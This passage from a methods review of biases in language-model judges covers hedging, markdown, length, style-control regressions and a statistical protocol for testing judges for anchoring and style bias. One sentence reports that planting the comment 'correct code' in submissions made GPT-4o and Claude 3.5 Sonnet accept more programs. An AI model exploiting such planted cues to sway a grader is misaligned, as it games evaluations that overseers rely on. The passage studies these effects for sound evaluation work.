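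Some of the changes in both directions are noise. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the same paper ten times, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, several times its shift for hedging. The other judges varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points. This noise hides the effect on a single paper but largely averages out over 504 papers.

Further tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues point more towards a penalty for heavy hedging than towards the reward for confident rhetoric that they describe. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the confident text was much closer to ordinary academic prose. All six judges rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions clearly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident text lowered the ratings from all three commercial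 judges. Removing words like "clearly" had a smaller effect, which was clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

How much of the penalty is unfair depends on what a reviewer takes a hedge to mean. The instructions required separate scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. An author who hedges every main result may have less faith in the evidence, and a human reviewer could reasonably take that into account. No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so the study can't compare the penalty with one from human reviewers.

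A second pair of rewrites imitated native and non-native academic English, and the same judges' mean ratings of the two versions differed by at most 0.1 points. To check whether judges could detect the difference in style, the researchers told the three commercial judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style. These judges then gave the native version the higher rating 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. They could therefore detect the difference, but it had little effect on their ratings under the normal instructions.

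In the study by Jadhav and colleagues, non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by about a point, but those essays contained mistakes, while both versions of each research paper were grammatical and publishable. The newer judges may also be less affected by style. Testing both kinds of phrasing with the same judges could separate these explanations.

Job interviews are a setting where hedging may matter more. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote answers to 100 interview questions in a confident and a hedged version, and checked by hand that the content matched. Seven older models, among them Phi-4 and Command R+, scored them on a five-point rubric. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610. The gap of 0.67 points is 20% of the confident average. (The abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the gap as a share of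 the hedged average.)

This shift is larger, relative to the length of the scale, than any in the peer-review study. However, an employer may want confident communication, and some of the judges' comments were about that. The judges also complained about a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues take these similar figures as a sign that both versions were equally detailed. If they were, the seven extra complaints about the hedged interviews are a sign that hedging lowered the judges' opinion of the content.

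The researchers chose hedging because women hedge more than men on average. The difference is small in the interview research they cite, where women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. The gap in scores between heavily hedged and unhedged answers is therefore much larger than what the average woman would lose.

### Markdown against plain prose

Markdown is a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, and chatbots use it constantly. The largest style effects in this area come from pairwise comparison. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Five judges then chose the better version or declared a tie, which was the correct verdict by design. The bias score is

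b = (share of verdicts for markdown) − (share of verdicts for prose),

so it runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that always declares a tie gets 0.

In the first version of the paper, all five judges had scores between 0.76 and 0.92. But the markdown answer always came first, so a preference for the first answer would have looked like a preference for markdown. The revision adds the same 50 pairs in the opposite order and averages the results from both orders. The table gives the revised figures and the results of two further tests.

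| Judge | Markdown bias, all topics | Mathematics | Creative writing | Markdown chosen on 30 pairs | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% | −0.04 |

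GPT-4o's score changed most. If it still scored at least 0.76 with markdown first, it must have scored −0.56 or lower with prose first, because the average was 0.10. It was mostly choosing whichever answer came first.

Soumik tested for position bias and found almost none, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. When the answers look different, a tie is less likely, and position can influence the choice. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) also uses a fixed order when its judge compares a plain answer with the same answer preceded by a single bullet point. That result also depends on the length of the answer, since one bullet is a bigger change to a short text.

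Four of the five judges still clearly preferred markdown after the correction. This preference might be sensible, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use, and it was generally stronger for technical questions than for creative writing. Soumik therefore asked two people, including himself, which version they would rather read for 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges.

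*Auditing the Judge* also argues for using human preferences to establish a judge's biases, but this comparison is small, and the human figure has a margin of about 13 points either way. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. Soumik excluded a third annotator who picked "Response 1" every time. The annotators also saw the formatting on the page, while a language model receives it as symbols such as asterisks. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), votes in a French chatbot arena go more often to answers with bold text, so readers may like some formatting more than these two annotators did.

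The results on length changed even more between the two versions of the paper. Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers without adding facts, and at first reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and the analysis had classified answers by their slot instead of their length. In the analysis by actual length, three judges preferred the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

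In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was better. The judges chose the longer version in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge biased towards long answers would do the same, so this test is informative only alongside the first. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o favoured the longer answer when the extra length added content, but not when it added filler. The two Gemini models and Llama favoured the longer answer in both cases.

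### From a preference to a score

A pairwise verdict records which version the judge preferred but not by how much. Suppose markdown raises the judge's impression of an answer by δ points, and its impression of each version also varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ. Without ties, the chance that it chooses markdown is

P = Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias score of 0.76 means that P is 0.88, which requires δ to be about 1.66σ. If σ is 0.1 points, markdown is worth only 0.17 points. If σ is 0.5, it is worth 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score could therefore reflect a large preference or a small one that it applies very consistently.

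The same model makes Soumik's comparison with people harder to interpret. Two readers who find markdown slightly easier to read but choose inconsistently might pick it 57% of the time, while a more consistent judge with an equally slight preference could pick it almost every time.

Both measures can be calculated from the peer-review ratings, which show that the two are only loosely connected. A score like Soumik's is the share of papers where the confident version did better minus the share where the hedged version did. It is 0.43 for Gemma 3 and 0.36 for GLM-4.7, so Gemma 3 had the more consistent preference, but its average rating fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for GLM-4.7.

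Rounding widens the gap between pairwise preferences and scores. A judge that slightly prefers markdown can pick the markdown answer in a pairwise comparison, but a difference of 0.17 points disappears for most answers on a whole-number scale. Finer scales may not help much. Popov allowed one decimal place, and three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) still made up 76% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings. A small average shift then means the judge gives one of these values slightly more often, so most answers keep their score and a few move by a whole point or so.

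Tripathi and colleagues compared pointwise and pairwise grading directly, and their results fit this account. Irrelevant features flipped far fewer of the pointwise results than of the pairwise ones. Pairwise studies can still show which features are worth testing.

Pointwise scoring does not guarantee a small effect, however, as the informal essays lost up to 1.90 points when graded alone. None of the pointwise experiments here varied markdown, so its effect on rubric scores remains open. Scoring each answer in Soumik's 50 pairs separately would test this directly, ideally under one rubric that covers only accuracy and another that includes clarity, which markdown might improve.

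## Statistical studies of style in large sets of judgments

Matched pairs take work to write, and each experiment tests only the changes researchers thought to make. Leaderboards provide far more data. By 2024, Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, had votes on over a million questions. Nobody rewrote those answers to isolate a feature, but they differ in length and layout, so a regression can estimate how strongly each feature is associated with winning.

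### A paired-choice model with style terms

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single strength and derives its chance of winning from the difference between the two strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

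Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each style term is a difference between their answers, and each γ is a weight that the regression estimates for all chatbots together. The length difference is relative to the combined length:

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Tokens are the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. A 20-token difference in length counts as 0.33 when the two answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but as only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

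Suppose γ₁ is 2 (an invented value), A writes 600 tokens and B writes 400. The length difference is 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the log-odds. If the chatbots are equally strong and format their answers alike, A's chance of winning is 60% instead of 50%. A style-controlled ranking uses only the β values, so it estimates how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

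The regression can separate strength from length because the strength difference is the same whenever the same two chatbots are compared, while the length difference varies from question to question. If chatbot A beats chatbot B more often when A's answer is unusually long, γ₁, the weight on length, goes up. The weight therefore comes mostly from variation between questions, but the adjustment applies it to the average length difference between chatbots.

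### The counterpart for rubric scores

For pointwise scores, the same idea gives

score = β_m + δ_t + ρ_j + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists + error,

where β_m is the quality of the system that wrote the answer, δ_t the easiness of the question and ρ_j the leniency of the judge. A paired comparison doesn't need the last two terms, because both answers have the same question and the same judge. The style terms now describe a single answer. Their weights are in score points, so if γ₂ is 0.1, each extra heading goes with a tenth of a point.

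Human marks on the same answers can serve as the measure of quality, but correcting for a judge's leniency with a single constant may not be enough. In Sunkavalli's audit of Portuguese essays, which were scored from 0 to 1000, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. If the strongest essays were also the longest, length would appear to lower scores in a regression of the gap between judge and human marks on length, even if the judge ignored length. A regression that allowed the judge's scores to rise more slowly than the human marks would avoid this mistake.

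### Style adjustments on leaderboards

AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a fixed baseline's, introduced the first widely used adjustment in 2024. It added length control to bring its rankings closer to human preferences. That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied style control to the human votes in Chatbot Arena. With this control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Among the style features, length had by far the largest weight, and markdown had a secondary influence.

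In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers did so 54% of the time. Arena's likely explanation for the second result is that some users ask the chatbot to insult them. A regression that includes only the answer's tone can't separate the effect of such requests from a general preference for negative answers.

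Style control is still used for model judgments in 2026. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) uses Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. The benchmark's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. Yorke also lists AlpacaEval among the evaluation pipelines built on model judges.

In her main experiment, Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same two sets of answers under different instructions. She explains that style control can't show whether style caused the verdicts to change. If the weights are fixed, the adjustment subtracts the same amount from both sides of the comparison and cancels out, and if they are refitted for each judge, it absorbs that judge's own response to length and formatting. In an earlier run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored one model 3.97 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, and refitting the weights reduced the gap to 1.95. The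 refitted weights may also have absorbed differences in how the judges assess content, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that style caused half the disagreement.

Style control doesn't remove noise either. When Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times with identical instructions and used Arena-Hard's own scoring method, the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

### Human votes and model judgments

A weight estimated from human votes reflects the voters' preferences, which a language model may not share. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024), an early comparison, fitted the same kind of statistical model to human votes from Chatbot Arena and to a language model's verdicts from WildBench, a benchmark of difficult questions from real users. The table gives each feature's average influence in rating points, which is its weight multiplied by the average size of the difference between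 two answers on that feature. For scale, the best and tenth-best models in Chatbot Arena were 50 points apart.

| Feature | Human votes | Model judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +40.8 | +48.5 |
| Position in the pair | +2.7 | +37.5 |
| Formality | −15.2 | −4.3 |
| Positive sentiment | +7.9 | +0.4 |
| Repetitiveness | −4.6 | +9.1 |
| Readability | +10.8 | −3.9 |

Readability raised ratings by about 11 points with human judges on Chatbot Arena and lowered them by about 4 with the model judge on WildBench. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that model judges prefer denser text. They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with short words and short sentences. Technical answers score low on it even when they are clear, and the two datasets had different questions and answers, so the reversal may come partly from the material. A fair test would have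 people and models judge the same pairs of answers.

The gap between 41 and 48 points for length may only mean that people vote less consistently than the model. But inconsistency can't explain effects with opposite signs, or why formality and sentiment affect people's votes more than the model's.

Human votes are a biased measure of quality. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), rules that ignored the quality that human labels were supposed to record still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Random guessing would reproduce about 50% if each label had two possible values.

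### Overall verdicts and the stated criteria

A regression can also test whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the rubric's criteria. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed the instructions of an earlier version of Arena-Hard so that the judge compared two answers on five criteria as well as overall. They then averaged the results for each chatbot and correlated each criterion's score with the overall score. Across four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

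Feuer and colleagues infer that judges give style more weight than factual accuracy. The correlations alone don't establish this, since real quality and a halo effect both make a chatbot's scores on different criteria rise together. The low correlation between conciseness and overall scores is more informative, because the rubric asked for concise answers.

Their better evidence comes from changing the answers of one high-scoring chatbot, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and having GPT-4o mini judge them again. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic, irritating tone cut the chatbot's score by 96%, and compressing them as much as possible cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. The changes differ in strength, since sarcasm affects every sentence while a single wrong fact is easy to miss.

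A follow-up moved from averages to single verdicts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, fitted

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict on one pair of answers, f₁ to f₅ are the judge's own verdicts on the five criteria, and ε is whatever they leave unexplained. A second version added squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The table gives the share of variance in the overall verdicts that neither version could explain.

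| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The 2025 paper interprets these figures as judges failing to apply their rubric, but two features of the setup would leave variance unexplained even if the judge followed the rubric. The researchers prompted the judge to decide how much each criterion should count for each task, but their regression uses one set of weights for all tasks, so it would fit poorly if, for example, correctness mattered most for code and style for poetry. They also recorded "no preference" when they could not extract a score, which happened in about 13% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments in the setting with the highest figure. These problems probably don't account for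 all of the 90%, but they make the figure a poor measure of how often the judge ignored the rubric.

The unexplained share fell to almost zero after conversion to a leaderboard. Averaging over 500 questions cancels much of the variation in single verdicts, so the averages can have a correlation of 0.999 even though the criteria explain single verdicts poorly. The close fit may also be partly due to the number of terms in the regression. The second version has 20 terms, and the largest groups of chatbots had only about a dozen members, so it could fit any ranking perfectly if it used one score per chatbot.

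Neither study measures style bias in the strict sense, because style was one of the criteria. The 2025 rubric included varied vocabulary, no unnecessary lists and a friendly, conversational tone.

### When better answers are also longer or tidier

The main weakness of all these regressions is that length and formatting may go together with quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. In a linear version of the model with length as the only style term, the estimate would be roughly

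estimated weight = γ + κ,

where γ is the real effect of length on the judge and κ is how much better an answer tends to be, for reasons missing from the regression, with each unit of extra length.

If judges don't care about length but longer answers contain more useful explanation, γ is zero and κ is positive. The adjustment then takes credit away from chatbots that explain their answers well. But if chatbots ramble when they don't know the answer, κ is negative and the estimated weight is too small, so some of the length bias stays in the ranking. Bias can also remain from features the regression leaves out, such as emojis and tone in the 2024 version of Chatbot Arena's adjustment.

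More votes make the estimate more precise but don't reduce its bias. Adding a direct measure of quality would help, as would randomizing a single style feature.

### An audit of failed code patches

Faros AI's *The effort halo*, an unreviewed company account from 2026, combines both approaches. Faros uses a language model to score code patches from 0 to 1 against a checklist of requirements for each task, without running the code. To hold quality constant, Faros looked at patches that passed none of their task's tests. On 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, the model whose failing patches got the highest average score (0.86) solved only 16% of all tasks. Failing patches from a model that solved 33% scored lower.

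Faros attributes the gap to coding style and calls it the effort halo. It reports that the gap persisted with two unnamed judge models and two scoring scales. It also compared the same model under different coding harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and assemble its patch. Failed patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with the Agentless harness and 0.47 with SWE-agent, while those from GPT-4o averaged 0.61 and 0.40.

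This doesn't hold quality constant as well as Faros claims. A harness affects which files the model reads and how it searches for a solution, so the patches may differ in substance as well as style. Passing no tests is also a coarse measure, because a nearly correct patch and a hopeless one can both fail every test. On another benchmark, Faros found that mechanical faults such as broken imports caused about 1% of the high-scoring failures, but that check would not catch a nearly correct patch with a small logical error.

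In the Faros audit, models whose failed patches got unexpectedly high scores also wrote more logging code (a correlation of 0.71), error handling (0.54) and comments (0.50). To test these correlations, Faros added the same features to failed patches without changing the faulty logic. Neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009 and comments praising the patch changed it by +0.003, neither distinguishable from zero. Adding logging, error handling and comments together to 149 Python patches lowered the average by 0.05, mainly because the judge marked the patches down for going beyond the scope of the task.

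A regression on logging or comments would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about what the judge rewards. Faros suggests that the judge responds to the overall structure of the code, but it inferred this by ruling out other explanations and didn't test it directly. It now treats differences below 0.07 points as ties. A difference of 0.07 points corresponds to about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

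### Agreement and conflict with matched rewrites

The regressions and Soumik's matched pairs agree only in part on length. The regressions show a strong preference for longer answers in both human and model judgments. Some of this is probably a preference for content, since two of Soumik's five judges favoured longer answers only when the extra length added content. Markdown appears to matter more in his matched pairs than in Chatbot Arena, where length dominated. However, Chatbot Arena's voters are people, and Soumik's two human annotators had only a weak preference for markdown.

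*Polyrating* found that formality slightly lowered an answer's rating with a model judge, whereas Jadhav and colleagues found that slang lowered essay scores by one to two points out of ten. These findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because chatbots seldom write in slang unless a user asks for it. A regression on chatbot answers therefore mostly compares a stiff tone with a relaxed one, and its estimate of formality's effect may not apply to a student who uses slang.

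Two sets of matched pairs gave conflicting results on whether comments in code influence a judge. In experiments by Moon and colleagues, the comment "correct code" made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept more programs, but praise in the comments had no measurable effect on Faros's judge. Faros's checklist may have kept its judge focused on the code better than a single yes-or-no question would have. The judges and programs also differed, however, so testing that explanation would require trying both formats with the same judge and programs.

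## How to test a rubric judge for anchoring and style bias

The studies of code comments disagreed, and the size and direction of other biases also varied with the judge and the prompt. Anyone who relies on a judge therefore needs to test it with the rubric and the kind of answers it will grade. The worked example uses invented scores from a judge that grades from 0 to 5, to one decimal place, with a pass mark of 4.0.

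### Five versions of the same prompt

To test for anchoring, a tester has the judge score each of 60 answers, some weak and some close to the pass mark, under five conditions. The mean scores are invented.

| What the prompt adds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.80 |
| A notice that the answer is a revision | 3.72 |
| The notice and an irrelevant number | 3.70 |
| The notice and an earlier score of 1.5 | 3.45 |
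| The notice and an earlier score of 4.5 | 3.78 |

This design adds a condition with an irrelevant number and one with a high earlier score, neither of which Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. It also leaves out the attempt number that their prompt included beside the earlier score.

The irrelevant number should look as much like an earlier score as possible, so it goes where the earlier score would go, under a neutral label such as "Queue time: 1.5 seconds". The judge sees each answer once with a queue time of 1.5 and once with 4.5, and the table gives the average. Each call starts a fresh conversation, and the calls run in random order so that a change in the service during the test affects all five conditions alike.

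The low earlier score lowers the mean by 0.35 in total, which splits into three steps:

3.45 − 3.80 = (3.72 − 3.80) + (3.70 − 3.72) + (3.45 − 3.70)

−0.35 = −0.08 − 0.02 − 0.25

The revision notice accounts for −0.08 and the presence of a number for −0.02. The remaining −0.25 appears only when the number is labeled as an earlier score. This split is valid only if the notice has the same effect with and without a score beside it. A sixth prompt, with the earlier score but no notice, would test this.

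The test should also count unusable replies. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B failed to return all three scores in 27.4% of the sets of three calls, while GPT-4.1 always returned them. If a judge breaks the output format more often on confusing answers or under one condition, the conditions' mean scores no longer cover the same answers. The comparison should therefore use only answers with a valid score under every condition.

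### The anchoring index

In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, described a way to measure anchoring in people. One group estimated a set of quantities without seeing any anchor. The researchers then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and showed them to other people as the low and high anchors. For the invented judge, the index that Huang and colleagues took from this work is

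(3.78 − 3.45) / (4.5 − 1.5) = 0.33 / 3 = 0.11.

For a judge, it is better to calculate the anchoring index from means than from medians, and to keep its sign. The median of coarse scores often stays the same even when many individual scores move, and a negative index means that scores move away from the anchor.

The index has a simple interpretation if the judge mixes its own score, b, with the earlier score, a:

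new score = (1 − w) × b + w × a

Changing a by one point changes the new score by w, so the index is the weight on the earlier score. With b = 3.70 and w = 0.11, the formula predicts means of 3.46 and 3.79, each within 0.01 of the table. The low earlier score had a larger effect than the high one (−0.25 compared with +0.08) simply because 1.5 is further from 3.70 than 4.5 is.

An index of 0.11 is low compared with the human range of 0.4 to 0.6, but people were estimating quantities they didn't know, whereas a judge is given the answer it grades. The failing score still lowered the average answer's grade by a third of a point.

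The high score might instead work only by cancelling the penalty that came with the revision notice, since a judge that sees a 4.5 can infer that nobody failed the answer. The mean of 3.78 is consistent with this explanation because it is no higher than the 3.80 without metadata. Testing weak answers can distinguish this explanation from a pull toward 4.5. Suppose an answer scores 2.50 without metadata and 2.40 with the notice and the irrelevant number. A pull toward 4.5 with a weight of 0.11 would raise the 2.40 by 0.11 × (4.5 − 2.4) = 0.23, to 2.63, while cancelling the penalty could only bring it back to 2.50.

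The anchors should also be plausible. The judge's own scores without metadata can serve as the no-anchor group. If the 15th percentile of those scores is 3.0, the judge might discount an earlier score of 1.5 as an obvious mistake. A second test with an anchor of 3.0 would be closer to what happens in practice.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated the effect of a number from the effect of its source. Models estimated factual quantities after seeing the same numbers, described either as random-number generator output or as figures from a reliable source. Jhang calculated an index for each description and subtracted one from the other. The same subtraction works with the queue times. If the mean score is 3.69 with a queue time of 1.5 and 3.71 with 4.5, the index for irrelevant numbers is below 0.01, so nearly all of the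 0.11 comes from the label "earlier score".

Jhang also notes that a model that knows the true quantity can reasonably ignore both numbers. Similarly, a judge may resist an anchor when an answer is easy to grade but follow it when the grade is doubtful, so the test set needs both kinds of answer.

### When the earlier score's value makes no difference

A flat response means the new score is the same whatever the earlier score was. If the means with 1.5 and 4.5 had both been 3.45, the index would be zero, but the average answer would still lose 0.35 points. The judge would be reacting to the existence of an earlier assessment and not to its value. The index would also be zero if both means had been 3.70, but then the earlier score would have no effect beyond that of the notice and the number. A report should therefore always give the means along with the index.

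A judge's response to an earlier score can also be flat over part of the scale. A judge influenced only by whether the answer passed would treat earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 alike, and its grades would then jump at 4.0, the pass mark. Comparing its grades after earlier scores of 3.5 and 4.2 would reveal this jump.

Finally, an average can be flat because some answers' scores move toward the anchor and others move away from it. The tester should therefore also calculate the index for each answer and look at the spread, after allowing for variation between runs of an unchanged prompt.

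### Crossing content with style

To test for style bias, the tester writes a correct answer to each of 60 questions, then a copy with one planted error, such as a wrong step in a calculation. The tester writes both in plain prose and again with headings, bullets and bold type. The judge scores all four versions separately, using a rubric that covers accuracy and gives no credit for layout. These mean scores are also invented.

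| Content | Plain | Formatted | Effect of formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.2 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Flawed | 2.9 | 3.4 | +0.5 |
| Gap | 1.3 | 1.0 | |

Formatting raised the scores of sound answers by 0.2 points and flawed answers by 0.5, narrowing the gap between them from 1.3 points to 1.0. A fixed bonus for a tidy layout would have left the gap unchanged. A test with only sound answers would have missed the larger effect on flawed ones.

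Formatting may make the error easier to overlook, but the gap could also have narrowed because the sound answers had less room to rise. The plain sound answers were 0.8 points below the maximum and the plain flawed ones 2.1 below it, and formatting closed about a quarter of the distance in both cases. If the judge's written feedback mentions the planted error in 50 of the 60 plain answers but only 35 of the formatted ones, formatting is probably hiding the error. It also helps to include sound answers that are too brief to score above about 3, because they have as much room to rise as the flawed ones. Such answers need a rubric that also covers completeness.

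Planting errors is safer than sorting existing answers into good and bad by their human marks. Human marks contain mistakes, so the lowest-marked answers include some that the marker underrated, and a second marker would tend to score those higher. In the Portuguese essays, judges scored the weakest essays above their human marks and the strongest below, a pattern that Sunkavalli warns is inflated by these marking errors. The English essays had two human raters, so Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's scores and compared the judges with the second. The pattern then held clearly on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other.

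### Blind checks and a human baseline

A script can turn a formatted answer into plain text by deleting the markdown symbols. This keeps every word but may still change the meaning. For example, a list under the heading "Common mistakes" reads differently if the heading runs into the previous paragraph. Changing the tone or grammar requires rewriting the answer, which carries a greater risk of changing its meaning.

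Two people who don't know what the study is about should compare each pair of versions, in random order. They list any claim that one version adds, drops, strengthens or weakens. For a flawed pair, they also confirm that both versions contain the planted error and no new one. The tester mixes in some decoy pairs with deliberate changes in content, to see how often the checkers notice. The tester then drops any pair that either checker rejects and reports how many were dropped.

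The human baseline repeats the experiment with people grading under the same rubric. Each grader sees only one version of an answer, because anyone who sees both will guess what the study is testing. If people score the formatted versions of flawed answers 0.1 higher and the judge scores them 0.5 higher, most of the judge's shift is specific to the judge. If people also score them 0.5 higher, the rewrite may have improved the content, or people may have the same bias. The graders' comments and the blind checks can help decide which.

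Randomizing which response appears first limits the damage from careless graders. Soumik shuffled which side the markdown version appeared on, separately for each annotator. The volunteer who chose "Response 1" every time therefore picked markdown 14 times and prose 16 times. If markdown had always come first, that volunteer would have seemed to prefer it all 30 times.

### How many answers to test

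For each answer, the tester subtracts the baseline score from the score under the changed condition. With 60 answers and a standard deviation of 0.6 in these differences, the 95% interval is roughly

±1.96 × 0.6 / √60 = ±0.15.

The effect of the low earlier score, −0.35, therefore has an interval from −0.50 to −0.20. If the other differences vary as much, the effect of the revision notice, −0.08, has an interval from −0.23 to 0.07, so the notice may have no effect. The anchoring index divides a difference by 3, so its interval is ±0.05. The narrowing of the quality gap, 0.3, is a difference between two differences. If these vary independently, its interval is about ±0.21, or from 0.09 to 0.51.

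The tester can get an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution by drawing 60 answers at random from the original 60, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the effect. Each drawn answer keeps its scores from every condition. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the answers belong to several types, such as summaries and code reviews, the tester draws separately within each type, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did with their 20 tasks.

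The draw has to pick answers rather than individual calls. A hundred calls on each of the 60 answers would give 6,000 differences. Treating them as independent would shrink the interval to about ±0.015, even if their standard deviation were still 0.6, and that interval would describe only those 60 answers.

Repeated calls still help a little. The variance of the differences is

τ² + 2σ² / k,

where τ is how much the true effect varies between answers, σ is how much a score varies when the judge repeats the same prompt, and k is the number of calls per condition. If σ is 0.3, half of the variance in the example (0.18 of 0.36) comes from reruns. The table compares three ways of testing one changed prompt against the baseline.

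| Plan | Calls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 answers, one call per condition | 120 | ±0.15 |
| 60 answers, three calls per condition | 360 | ±0.12 |
| 120 answers, one call per condition | 240 | ±0.11 |

Doubling the number of answers helps more than tripling the calls, and costs less.

### Changes that happen anyway

Scoring every answer twice with the baseline prompt measures rerun noise. Suppose 12% of scores change between these two runs and 31% change when the prompt contains the low earlier score. The difference of 19 percentage points is a better measure of the anchor's influence than the full 31%. The average score should be nearly the same in both baseline runs. If it isn't, something in the service probably changed during the test.

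The test should use the same temperature the judge will use for grading. When Sunkavalli compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the higher setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge, but mean scores differed by at most 9 points on a scale of 1000. A test at temperature 0 can therefore give a fair estimate of the average shift, but it understates how often a student's grade would change on a rerun.

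For pass/fail decisions, only the answers whose decision changes are informative. If 11 of the 60 answers go from pass to fail and two go from fail to pass, the tester calculates how often a split at least that uneven would occur if both directions were equally likely, which is about 2% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Detecting small changes in the share of correct decisions takes far more answers. Soumik estimates that a comparison on 400 items can reliably detect only changes of at least four to five percentage points.

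### Many tests and false alarms

A full audit involves many comparisons. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and applying a stricter limit to the smaller ones. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With p-values of .001, .013, .03 and .20, the limits are .0125, .0167, .025 and .05. The first two results are significant, but the third is not, although .03 would have passed as a single test.

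Soumik tested 20 combinations of judge and prompting method, and five had p-values below .05. Only two or three remained significant after Holm's correction (the paper gives both numbers).

Sunkavalli used a method that accounts for overlap between the tests. If changing the model version made no difference, each essay's change in score would be as likely to be positive as negative. The method randomly flips the signs of these changes many times, each time recording the largest average shift across all the version changes. An observed shift counts only if it exceeds 99% of those maximums.

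Before collecting data, the tester should write down the planned tests and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Jhang did this for 45 tests of several judgment biases. Eleven effects were statistically clear in the predicted direction, but only one exceeded the plan's threshold for a meaningful effect.

### Showing that a bias is too small to matter

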